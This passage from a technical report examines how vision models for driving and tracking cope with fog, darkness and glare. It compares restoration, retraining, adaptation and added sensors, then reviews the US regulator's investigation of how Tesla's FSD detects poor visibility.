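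Pierson's argument is persuasive when a person checks the output, because software that directs an analyst to the right part of a huge image can save time even if it makes many mistakes. But that doesn't make the software accurate enough for every task. She writes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. She also insists that outputs used for targeting need validation across sensors, conditions and time, which a demonstration with one sensor on one day can't provide.

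Disclosure can make even a flattering video useful. A developer who reads Chen's account of the Gemini prompts can repeat them with other pictures and knows that swapping two empty cups may cause an error. Tesla could have captioned its video "prototype on a prepared route, after test runs with mistakes". With that caption, the video would have impressed fewer people but been fair evidence of what the engineers hoped to build.

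Some organisations now require written disclosure for their own models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's computer vision work, has introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, according to MeriTalk. A model card is a short document that typically covers a model's training data, test results and known limits. It helps a viewer only if it gives results for each condition, because a single average would hide a sharp drop in performance in snow.

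### What a viewer needs to know

Before treating a video as evidence about use, a viewer would need the answers to these questions:

- How many takes and scenes did the developers try, and how did they choose the one they published?
- Had they trained, tested or adjusted the system on this scene or route before?
- Did the model receive live video, or still frames that a person had picked? Did it also receive typed hints, a prepared map or fresh clicks?
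- Where are the cuts, and how long did the system really take to respond?
- How long did it run before its first error, and what happened then?
- How many false alarms did it produce in footage without the object?
- What were the light, weather, viewing angle, frame rate and size of the object in pixels, and how common are such conditions where the system will work?
- Do the printed confidences match the share of correct answers in those conditions?
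- Can users get the version in the video?

Few companies will answer all of these questions in a caption. They could more simply publish every take from one afternoon, uncut, including the failures. A viewer who saw two successes in ten takes would learn much more than one who saw only the better success, although ten takes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

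## Restoring images, retraining models and adding sensors

A developer whose detector misses pedestrians in fog can try four remedies. The first is to clean each image with software before the detector receives it. The second is to retrain the detector on correctly labelled degraded images, and the third is to adapt it using unlabelled footage of the new condition. The fourth is to add a sensor, such as radar, that is less affected by fog than a camera is.

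| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | New information about the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | The image | Pairs of clean and degraded images | No |
| Training on degraded examples | The model | Degraded images with labels | No |
| Adaptation | The model | Unlabelled footage of the condition | No |
| More sensors | The input | Hardware, alignment and new training data | Yes |

The first three remedies work with the same camera image, so they can't help if the pedestrian has left no trace in it.

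### Why a cleaner image can be harder to use

Restoration software learns from pairs of images to estimate the clean version of a degraded one. Suppose a murky patch at the roadside could be bare road with a brightness of 40 or a pedestrian's coat with a brightness of 60, and that 10% of such patches are coats. If the software was trained to minimise the average squared error, the best estimate is the mean, 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42. The restored patch is smooth and free of noise, but if it shows a coat, it is now only two brightness levels away from bare road, and a detector trained on clean photographs will probably miss it.

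When a murky patch could be either road or a pedestrian's coat, software trained to produce sharp, natural-looking images draws one or the other. Suppose ten of 100 such patches are really coats. If the software draws coats at that same rate but cannot tell which patches contain them, it will erase about nine of the ten real coats and paint about nine onto empty road. Every restored image will look convincing. A detector working on the original patch could have reported a possible pedestrian with low confidence, but the restored image no longer shows that the patch was unclear.

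The usual measures of image quality barely reflect this damage because they average over the whole picture. A distant pedestrian of 4 × 10 pixels covers 40 of the two million pixels in a high-definition frame. Software that cleans each video frame separately may also generate slightly different texture each time, making an unchanged object seem to change.

Restoration can still help by making an image more like the ones the detector trained on. Only tests on the detector's own task can show whether that benefit outweighs the lost detail. On one of the two datasets in the ELVIS tests, brightening dark video before passing it to the model worked nearly as well as retraining, but on the other it did clearly worse.

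### RobustPVOS: SAM 2 in real bad weather

*Robust Promptable Video Object Segmentation* (Lee, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares restoration and retraining on real video. Its benchmark, RobustPVOS, was released in May 2026 and contains 351 real clips. ACDC supplies 149 driving clips recorded in fog, rain, snow or darkness. The other 202 clips come from MVSeg, and the main tests use only the difficult ones, called MVSeg-adv. The researchers gave each object a consistent identity and left out clips with mild conditions or static objects. The model receives prompts for up to three objects per clip and has to follow those objects to the end.

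The YouTube-VOS-C test adds eight types of artificial corruption to ordinary videos. The strength of each corruption varies smoothly during a clip, so fog can thicken or clear.

The table gives J&F scores. URIE and AirNet restore each frame before SAM 2 processes it. GaRA adjusts the network to each frame separately, and MoGA is the method the paper proposes.

| Method | ACDC driving clips | MVSeg-adv | Artificial corruption | Same videos, clean |
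|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 63.5 | 69.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| URIE, then SAM 2 | 60.9 | 69.6 | 78.6 | – |
| AirNet, then SAM 2 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | – |
| SAM 2 with GaRA | 61.3 | 69.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SAM 2 with MoGA | 64.5 | 71.8 | 79.9 | 82.6 |

Both restorers lowered the score on the driving clips and made little difference elsewhere. They date from 2020 and 2022, so this result is only weak evidence about newer software.

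SAM 2 scored 63.5 in real bad weather and 82.2 on clean video, but how much of that gap is due to weather is unknown. The two scores come from different videos and objects, and they are averaged differently. The ACDC score is an average over classes, which gives rare classes extra weight, while the other scores are averages over objects and clips. Only the artificial test has a clean counterpart, and there SAM 2 lost 3.5 points. ACDC's drivers repeated each route in clear weather, but the benchmark has no score for those drives.

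### How MoGA uses each object's memory

In a foggy frame, a nearby van may keep most of its contrast while a distant cyclist is barely visible. MoGA (Memory-object-conditioned Gated-rank Adaptation) can correct the network differently for each, using object pointers, the compact vectors that SAM 2's memory bank stores for each object.

MoGA keeps SAM 2's original weights in its memory-attention step and adds a correction made of 128 small pieces. For one object, the output of a corrected layer is

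h = W₀x + (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ zₜᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ · x).

Here x is the layer's input and W₀ contains the original weights. The product aᵢ · x measures how strongly the input matches a learned pattern aᵢ, and the piece adds a learned change bᵢ in proportion to that match. The gate zₜᵢ switches the piece off (0) or on (1). A small network sets the gates from the object's pointer for frame t, and the layer averages the corrections over the T stored pointers.

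All objects share the same 128 pieces, but the van's pointers can switch on a different selection from the cyclist's. The selection changes gradually because it depends on several earlier frames. Training on artificially corrupted videos adjusts the gates to reduce errors in the final masks, without specifying which pieces suit fog or darkness.

MoGA raised the score on MVSeg-adv from 69.6 to 71.8. LoRA, a standard method that trains a similar correction without gates, reached 70.9, as did a version of MoGA that combined all the objects' pointers into one summary. More than half of the gain can therefore come from ordinary training on degraded video, and the rest seems to depend on treating each object separately. Retraining all 80.9 million of SAM 2's parameters gave 71.5, slightly below MoGA, which trained only 1.1 million.

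MoGA scored 0.4 points higher than SAM 2 on clean video, so there was no measured loss there. Its gain on the ACDC clips was small, at one point, and came more from better outlines (F rose by 1.6) than from better overlap (J rose by 0.5).

Clip length affected scores far more than the choice of method. When Lee and colleagues joined six-second clips from the same video into sequences of about 42 seconds, SAM 2's score fell from 69.6 to 52.3 and MoGA's from 71.8 to 56.2. MoGA may still have a weakness in long clips because the pointers come from the model's earlier output. If SAM 2 has switched to the wrong cyclist, MoGA will choose its corrections for that cyclist.

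### PGE-SAM: enhancing features instead of pixels

*PGE-SAM* (Nguyen, Mai and Le, 2026) tested two newer restorers, MoCE-IR and DCPT, as preprocessing for the original SAM. It used four collections of ordinary photographs with three levels of artificial damage. Each test began with clicks or a box and continued with corrective clicks, for five steps in all. The table shows IoU averaged over the four collections.

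| Method | Heavy damage | Medium | Light | Undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 67.0 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 |
| MoCE-IR, then SAM | 68.8 | 72.9 | 74.6 | – |
| DCPT, then SAM | 66.8 | 71.3 | 74.0 | – |
| PGE-SAM | 77.0 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

MoCE-IR helped a little with heavy damage and hardly at all with light damage. On a different set of 15 degradations, MoCE-IR lowered the average from 79.4 to 77.9, while DCPT raised it to 80.1. A restorer that helps with one kind of damage may not help with another.

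PGE-SAM, the researchers' own method, changes the features that SAM's image encoder computes, not the pixels themselves. It turns the user's clicks, any box and the previous mask into a map of where the object probably is, to focus the enhancement there. It also uses features from earlier layers of the encoder, which retain more detail about edges. It is trained both to produce the correct mask and to make the object's features resemble those from the undamaged image.

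The segmentation aim was essential. In a test on damaged medical images, a small version of the enhancer scored 75.7 when trained with both aims and 19.0 without the segmentation aim. The unmodified model scored 25.4, so training the enhancer only to make the features look cleaner was worse than not using it. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the resemblance aim covered only the object, not the background. Dropping the resemblance aim instead lowered the full small model's score by only about three points.

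PGE-SAM beat SAM by 2.3 points even on undamaged photographs, so some of its advantage has nothing to do with degradation. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the part of SAM that draws masks, using the same click procedure as in the test. On the two collections absent from training, PGE-SAM's advantage was 7 to 10 points under heavy damage and 1 to 2 points on undamaged images, so most of the gain under heavy damage appears to be robustness.

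The gains on real images were smaller. IoU rose from 78.1 to 80.6 on low-light photographs and from 92.3 to 93.2 on photographs of bad weather and unusual lighting. These gains are similar in size to those on undamaged images, so they are weak evidence that PGE-SAM repairs the effects of real darkness or weather. The simulated user placed corrective clicks by comparing the prediction with the correct mask, but a person looking at a foggy photograph may not see where the mask is wrong.

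### ROVA: the same answer with and without rain

Training on degraded examples can also help models that answer questions about video. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, He, Boo and Yoon (2026) found that one such model answered "turn left" when something blocked the view and "turn right" in fog, although the correct answer both times was to go ahead.

The ROVA training method gives the model a clean video and a copy disturbed by weather, changed lighting, an obstruction or camera motion. It also shuffles the frames. It rewards the model for answering correctly, using the required format, and giving similar reasoning and answers on both copies, with the clean copy as the fixed reference.

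The model also sorts the training examples by difficulty. ROVA discards those the model already answers confidently, trains on moderately difficult ones immediately, and stores very difficult ones to retry later. This avoids using much of the training on videos that are too easy or too damaged to learn from.

The researchers tested the method on PVRBench, which has more than 9,000 videos with 12 kinds of artificial disturbance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

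| Model | Disturbed, before | Disturbed, with ROVA | Clean, before | Clean, with ROVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33 | 47 | 51 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 45 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL, 13 billion | 40 | 52 | 53 | 56 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 31 | 40 | 46 | 47 |
| Embodied-R, 7 billion | 42 | 50 | 54 | 55 |

All five models improved on disturbed video without losing accuracy on clean video. But training the smallest Qwen model took 134 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for standard reinforcement learning.

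Part of the gain came from testing on the same four families of disturbances used in training, but some of it carried over to new ones. A model trained only with weather and obstructions answered 53% of questions correctly under camera shake and 54% under changed lighting, about seven points more than a model trained with random masks of a fixed shape. This is more encouraging than the older finding that training on one type of blur did not help with others. However, He and colleagues generated all the disturbances in software, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain in real rain.

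### Adapting a tracker without labels

Adaptation methods avoid the slow work of labelling night or fog footage by letting a model produce its own training labels, known as pseudo-labels.

In *UMDATrack*, Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary daytime tracking videos. They used an image generator, Stable Diffusion-Turbo, to make dark, foggy or rainy versions of some frames, with prompts such as "car in the night". The generated frames amounted to less than 2% of the daytime data.

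Two copies of the tracker then learn together. The "teacher" predicts a box in each generated frame, and the "student" trains on that box as if it were correct. The student also trains on daytime videos with real labels. The teacher's weights θ_T follow the student's weights θ_S slowly:

θ_T ← 0.99 θ_T + 0.01 θ_S.

This slow update prevents one bad batch from changing the teacher much. Wrong boxes can still cause harm, because the student learns the teacher's mistakes and passes them back. UMDATrack reduces the problem by penalising differences between the two copies in predicted object location and confidence. In a second stage, it freezes the main network and trains a small adapter for each weather condition.

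On NAT2021, a collection of real drone videos shot at night, the full method raised the tracker's AUC from 49.1 to 54.6. The generated frames alone raised it to 50.9. Their quality mattered, since replacing the generator with CycleGAN, an older method of changing an image's style, lowered the full method's score to 51.1.

UMDATrack improves more on its own baseline than on the best alternatives. ARTrackV2, a general tracker without special weather training, scored 53.1 on NAT2021. On the AVisT bad-weather videos, UMDATrack scored 60.5 and DropTrack, another general tracker, scored 59.6. A developer might get most of the benefit by choosing a better tracker.

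UMDATrack needs the original daytime videos during adaptation, which may be unavailable if they are private or too large to store. SFDATrack, by Yao and colleagues, instead starts from a trained tracker and unlabelled bad-weather clips. The teacher receives a lightly altered version of each clip and the student a heavily altered one, so the student has to find the same object under harder conditions. The method also groups features by weather condition and trains the tracker to keep what the groups share.

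It raised AUC on NAT2021 from 51.2 to 56.8, about two points above UMDATrack, but on AVisT its lead was only 0.4 points. It runs more slowly, at 91 frames per second compared with 138, although the two speeds come from different graphics cards. The adaptation clips were UMDATrack's artificial versions of GOT-10k videos, and adapting to raw footage from a new night camera would be a harder test.

Neither method's published results include a score on ordinary daytime video after adaptation, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. The risk seems greater for SFDATrack, because it no longer trains on the daytime examples that could prevent such a loss. A developer could easily check by rerunning the daytime test.

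### What other sensors can add

Lidar measures distance precisely, but radar keeps working in fog that weakens lidar. Radar also measures relative speed, and newer "4D" radar adds height, which helps distinguish a car from a bridge above it.

A thermal camera can detect a warm pedestrian on an unlit road, and it often works better than an ordinary camera through smoke or thin haze. It can't reliably pick up painted signs or traffic-light colours, and a pedestrian may fade into the background when the road is about as warm as skin or clothing. Dense fog also weakens the signal. Yao and colleagues point out that trackers combining ordinary and thermal images need many labelled examples from both.

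Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal as soon as its brightness changes by a large enough amount, often within microseconds, instead of waiting for a regular frame. Event cameras are therefore useful for fast motion and for scenes that mix deep shadow with bright light. They capture movement that an ordinary camera with a low frame rate would miss between frames. However, a motionless object in front of a motionless camera produces almost no output, and in very dim light noise can trigger false events.

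A gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance should return. This timing excludes much of the light scattered by nearer fog. *SAMFusion* (2025) combined a gated camera with an ordinary camera, lidar and radar, and found that all four together worked best. The added sensors were particularly helpful for detecting pedestrians in low light.

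### Removing sensors one at a time

A combined score doesn't show which sensors the result depends on. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, therefore trained one network to cope with any combination of camera, lidar and 4D radar, then removed sensors without retraining it. The network converts each sensor's data into an overhead map of the road. For each patch of the map, it gives more weight to the sensors with useful information.

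The table shows average precision for cars on K-Radar, a real driving dataset that includes sleet and heavy snow. A predicted three-dimensional box counts as correct if its IoU with the labeled box is at least 0.3.

| Sensors in use | All conditions | Normal weather | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 78.8 | 74.2 | 65.8 |
| Without the camera | 77.3 | 77.7 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
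| Without lidar | 52.7 | 49.1 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Without radar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar only | 73.0 | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Radar only | 47.3 | 40.7 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Camera only | 14.8 | 14.9 | – | – |

Removing radar lowered the score by half a point in normal weather, 10 points in sleet, and almost 9 in heavy snow, where removing lidar lowered it by the same amount. For buses and trucks in heavy snow, the score fell from 68.9 to 39.6 without radar. Someone who tested the system only in good weather might conclude that the radar wasn't worth paying for.

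We can't judge what a good camera system would do from this experiment, in which the camera appears nearly useless. The researchers used a single forward-facing view, shrunk to 704 × 256 pixels, and trained the camera's network only on normal and overcast scenes. The camera scored only 14.9 even in normal weather, so bad weather can't explain its weakness. The test also requires accurate three-dimensional boxes, which favours sensors that measure distance directly. Lidar may have had a further advantage if annotators relied on it to place the boxes used as correct answers.

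*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocked the camera and lidar in turn and reported a large drop in detection without lidar.

### When an extra sensor does harm

Another sensor adds information but can also add errors. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, simply combining radar with lidar gave slightly worse results than lidar alone, in fog as well as in clear or overcast weather.

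Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured how much a blocked camera harms detection. They added a camera to two lidar-radar detectors, 3D-LRF and L4DR, and grouped K-Radar's recordings by how much of the camera's view was covered by snow, rain or fog. The scores are average precision for cars on a top-down map.

| System | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
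| With a camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| With a camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| With a camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| With a camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

The camera helped when its view was clear, but 3D-LRF's score fell by more than 13 points when the view was fully blocked, even though the lidar and radar data hadn't changed.

RAF (Reliability-Aware Fusion) estimates how reliable each part of an image is. People label only whole images, as clean, mixed or noisy. During training, the software compares the image features at each point with the lidar and radar features for the same place, and learns to associate agreement with clean images and disagreement with noisy ones. A small network then learns to predict this reliability from the image alone. At the default setting, an area rated completely unreliable keeps 20% of its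 influence.

The explicit training signal was necessary. When Park and colleagues let L4DR learn the weights from detection errors alone, its overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, whereas the full method reached 82.0. RAF removed nearly all the harm from the blocked camera and kept most of the benefit of a clear one. RAF does not yet estimate the reliability of lidar or radar, which can also fail. Adding the camera slowed L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second.

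### Tesla's cameras and Waymo's mix of sensors

Tesla began selling cars without radar in 2021 and relies on cameras for its driver-assistance software. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

Tesla's best argument is that driving is mainly a problem of interpretation. Roads, signs and signals are designed for eyes, and people drive without lidar or radar. If an image contains enough information and the model still fails, better training may solve the problem. LiDSeg recovered much of the performance lost in artificial fog this way. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which can then collect rare examples for training. In 2025, Elon Musk also argued that extra sensors can make driving less safe, because when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, the system has to choose which to use, and a wrong choice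 can cause an accident.

Waymo's best argument is that different sensors fail for different reasons. When dense fog gives a distant coat and the road the same pixel value, radar may still receive an echo. Lidar measures the distance to an unfamiliar object directly, whereas a camera system has to infer it.

A calculation shows why both arguments have merit. Suppose cameras miss an obstacle once in 100 encounters, and lidar and radar together miss it once in 20. If the failures are independent and the car reacts when either system detects something, it misses one obstacle in 2,000, but it also reacts to the false alarms of both systems. If it waits for both to agree, it misses about 6 in 100, which is worse than the cameras alone. The advantage of extra sensors also shrinks if heavy snow makes both systems fail together.

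The fusion studies support part of each position. Park and colleagues found that a poorly combined sensor can do harm but that software can remove most of that harm, which weakens the claim that disagreement between sensors is a reason to leave some out. Paek and Kong found that radar was most valuable in conditions where cameras and lidar work poorly. But they used a single, poorly performing camera, so their study didn't test a system like Tesla's, which has several cameras and far more training data.

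A fair comparison would put a strong camera-only system and a strong multi-sensor system on the same roads in the same weather, and count missed obstacles, needless braking and how often each system did not drive because of the conditions. A camera-only car can be safe in dense fog if it reliably detects the poor visibility and stops, but it would then be less useful there than a car whose radar and lidar still work. One question in the US regulator's investigation is whether Tesla's software detects poor visibility well enough.

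## Recognising that the view is too poor to continue

A car whose cameras can't detect a pedestrian in dense fog may still avoid hitting one if it recognises the fog in time and slows down. This ability, called degradation detection, is separate from performing well in poor visibility. One car might detect most obstacles in moderate fog but keep the same speed when the fog thickens and it starts to miss them. Another might lose sight of obstacles much sooner but slow down whenever its view shortens. The second car has the weaker perception model and takes longer to arrive, but it is probably safer.

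Scores such as mAP and HOTA don't measure whether a system recognises that its view is too poor to continue. A system that misses a hidden pedestrian gets the same score whether or not it warns that its view is blocked.

### Signs of a degraded view

Software can measure some properties of an image without recognising anything in it. A large share of saturated pixels suggests glare. A patch that stays the same while the car moves suggests dirt on the lens.

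In fog, the software can estimate how far the camera sees. Since contrast in fog falls as exp(−βd), lane markings can serve as a test pattern. If the paint is 55 brightness steps above the asphalt at 10 m but only 20 steps above it at 30 m, then

β = ln(55/20) / (30 − 10) ≈ 0.05 per metre.

Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β, or 60 m here. An object with low contrast disappears at a shorter distance. At 60 m, a coat that is 20 steps brighter than the road in clear air would be only one step brighter. The estimate also assumes daylight, uniform fog and equally fresh paint at both distances.

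Such measures describe the image without accounting for what the task requires. An empty country road at night has low contrast even when the headlights show everything that matters. In daylight, a low sun may hide a cyclist but hardly change an average over the whole image, because the rest of the frame is sharp.

Disagreement between sensors is more direct evidence. If radar receives a strong echo from 80 m ahead and the camera detects nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it fails when both sensors miss the same object. Park and colleagues trained their RAF network on this kind of disagreement. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but the same fog affects them all. The car can also compare its view with a map or with its own earlier detections. If a vehicle 50 m ahead disappears from the tracker without turning off the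 road, the view may have deteriorated.

The perception model's confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but it can be the most misleading. A detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws, so an object it misses has no score. For example, if fog hides the farthest of three cars, the average confidence for the remaining two can be higher than it was for all three.

| Distance of the car | Confidence in clear air | Confidence in fog |
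|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 40 m | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80 m | 0.50 | No box |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Confidence can also stay high on wrong detections, as it did in the Air Force test, but there an analyst had a bounding box to check. When the model misses an object completely, its output is the same as for an empty road. One remedy is to train the model to label each patch of road as clear, occupied or not visible, so that its output distinguishes an empty road from a poor view.

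### Misses, false alarms and late alerts

A degradation detector can miss a bad view or raise an alarm in a good one. Suppose the view is too poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the good ones gives 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones. About two-thirds of the warnings are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the bad minutes.

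These counts can also hide late alerts. If a tester marks each minute as caught or missed, an alert half a second before a crash counts as a success. A useful test would therefore also record how long before the danger each alert came.

### Two seconds to an obstacle

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 60 m of visibility reaches a stationary obstacle 2 seconds after it comes into view. On a dry road, firm braking slows a car by about 7 m/s every second. The distance needed to stop is

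v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 m,

so the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes at once. Each moment of delay raises the speed of the impact.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 28 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 45 m | 59 km/h |
| 1 s | 30 m | 79 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 95 km/h |
| 2 s | 0 m | 108 km/h |

An attentive driver needs roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds to react, so a warning that comes only when the obstacle appears does very little to prevent a collision. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², braking alone would take about 112 m.

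The car has to slow down before any obstacle appears. With a delay of τ seconds, it can stop within a visible distance d if its speed is at most

v = a(√(τ² + 2d/a) − τ).

For d = 60 m and a = 7 m/s², the limit is about 26 m/s if software brakes after half a second and 20 m/s if a person brakes after 1.5 seconds. For a driver who has looked away and needs 2.5 seconds, it is about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h.

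Suppose the car is approaching a fog bank and must slow from 30 to 20 m/s before it gets there. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 125 m. If the driver needs 5 seconds to look up, understand the warning and take over, the car covers another 150 m, so the alert has to come about 275 m before the fog. That is feasible when the fog is visible from a distance or thickens slowly. A dust cloud blowing across the road, or low sun at the top of a hill, may not allow that much warning. The car then has to start braking by itself, at some risk of being hit from behind.

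### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) handles poor visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the versions under investigation require a driver to supervise. NHTSA opened the case on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA initially described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

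On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). It also raised the estimated number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal, and had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure of FSD's degradation detection to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately (NHTSA, 2026, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*).

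In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Losing track of a vehicle could in principle trigger a warning, but such a warning would not help when FSD never detected the vehicle.

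Tesla introduced its degradation detector in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. NHTSA gives both dates but doesn't state that the crash prompted the update. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

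Tesla's own analysis concluded that the updated detector, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. Even in those three, an earlier alert might still have come too late to prevent the crash. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the update would have helped in the other six. NHTSA doesn't explain what distinguished the three, so the figure can't be used as a success rate for the new detector.

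Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles aren't enough to determine how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare. That would require the distance driven with FSD in such conditions and the crash rate of people driving without it in the same conditions. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting. The agency has alleged a defect but has not yet established one, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

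### The letter of July 2026

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent 24 numbered requests to Tesla, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asked for the quantities that the stopping-distance calculation needs.

NHTSA wants Tesla to give the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, Tesla must state the known conditions for each figure, such as fog density or visibility range. If it has no such measurements or comparable test data, it must describe how it expects performance to compare with performance in clear conditions and explain the basis for its answer.

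The agency also divides the warning process into intervals:

- from the moment the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to continue or disengage
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

For each crash, the letter asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and for the car's speed at that moment. The answers could show whether the detector failed to recognise the fog or recognised it but warned the driver too late. The letter also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

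NHTSA also asks Tesla about two versions of the detector, named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" in the letter. For each, it requests the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms, the alarm threshold, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. Separately, it asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking linked to poor visibility and whether that increased the number of misses.

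The driver also has to notice a correct alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it tested how they affect drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A less prominent alert may annoy drivers less when it is false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it.

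The "photon-count" questions concern a claim from Tesla's April 2025 earnings call. According to NHTSA, the company described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare. In its letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description of the capability, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. The agency also asks whether the cars that crashed had the capability and whether it would have helped.

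The name suggests that the model works from the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed image. If so, it could preserve small differences that ordinary processing rounds away or clips. It could not recover detail lost in saturated pixels, and it would do little to help detect a distant pedestrian in dense fog.

### Tesla's position

Tesla advertises on its website that FSD "Drives for You", but states in a footnote that the driver must supervise actively and that the car is not autonomous. This requirement is the company's best defence, because a person at the wheel can see fog or glare without an alert and is responsible for slowing down. The crash reports suggest a weakness in relying on the driver, who can see the fog and still not know that the software has lost track of the car ahead. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that the conditions were inhibiting FSD, or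 that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla's other public statements make the footnote less convincing. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The company also replied to a video of FSD driving in poor visibility, writing that the software "can drive in whiteout conditions". One successful drive can't show whether a driver would get a warning in time when the software fails. NHTSA quotes both statements and asks Tesla whether they match the system's intended capabilities and its performance in testing or use.

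Tesla had until August 12 to reply. NHTSA then extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, the crashes and the design of the alerts (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers about detection distances, alert timings and the detector's error counts were still due on August 12. The investigation was still under way in early October, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

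### Limits by hour

An operator can also specify in advance the conditions under which its cars may drive, such as roads, hours and weather. These conditions form the system's operational design domain. A limit on hours works even if the cameras give no sign of trouble, and it takes effect before a car sets out.

Tesla limits the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. The service started in June 2025 with invited passengers and ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m., and on October 3, 2026, Musk announced that it would move to 11 p.m. According to Potter, Musk said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

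A kitten is a good example because it is small and may barely contrast with the road. At a distance where a person covers 40 × 100 pixels, a kitten might cover 15 × 9. If its fur is 1% brighter than the road and each pixel collects 100 photoelectrons, with the same read noise as before, the pooled contrast-to-noise ratio is about 1.1, compared with 30 for the person in the 5% brighter coat. Musk maintains that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when the AI uses the photon count. More sensitive processing might help with the kitten, but it can't remove photon noise.

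A closing time is a crude substitute for measuring visibility. The sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m. in early October, so Tesla's cars were already driving in the dark for more than two hours before the old closing time. The street is hardly darker at 10.30 than at 9.30. The limit does reduce the dark hours in which a car could meet an animal, and traffic and animal activity may change late in the evening. But it doesn't stop a car from missing a dark-coated cat at 9 p.m. or driving in thick fog at noon.

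The pet problem overlaps less directly with NHTSA's investigation than Potter thinks. The investigation concerns FSD with a supervising driver. The July letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness and wipers may clear general rain.

### Limits by weather

Waymo, whose robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, has suspended service several times because of storms. On December 25, 2025, it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of an official flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

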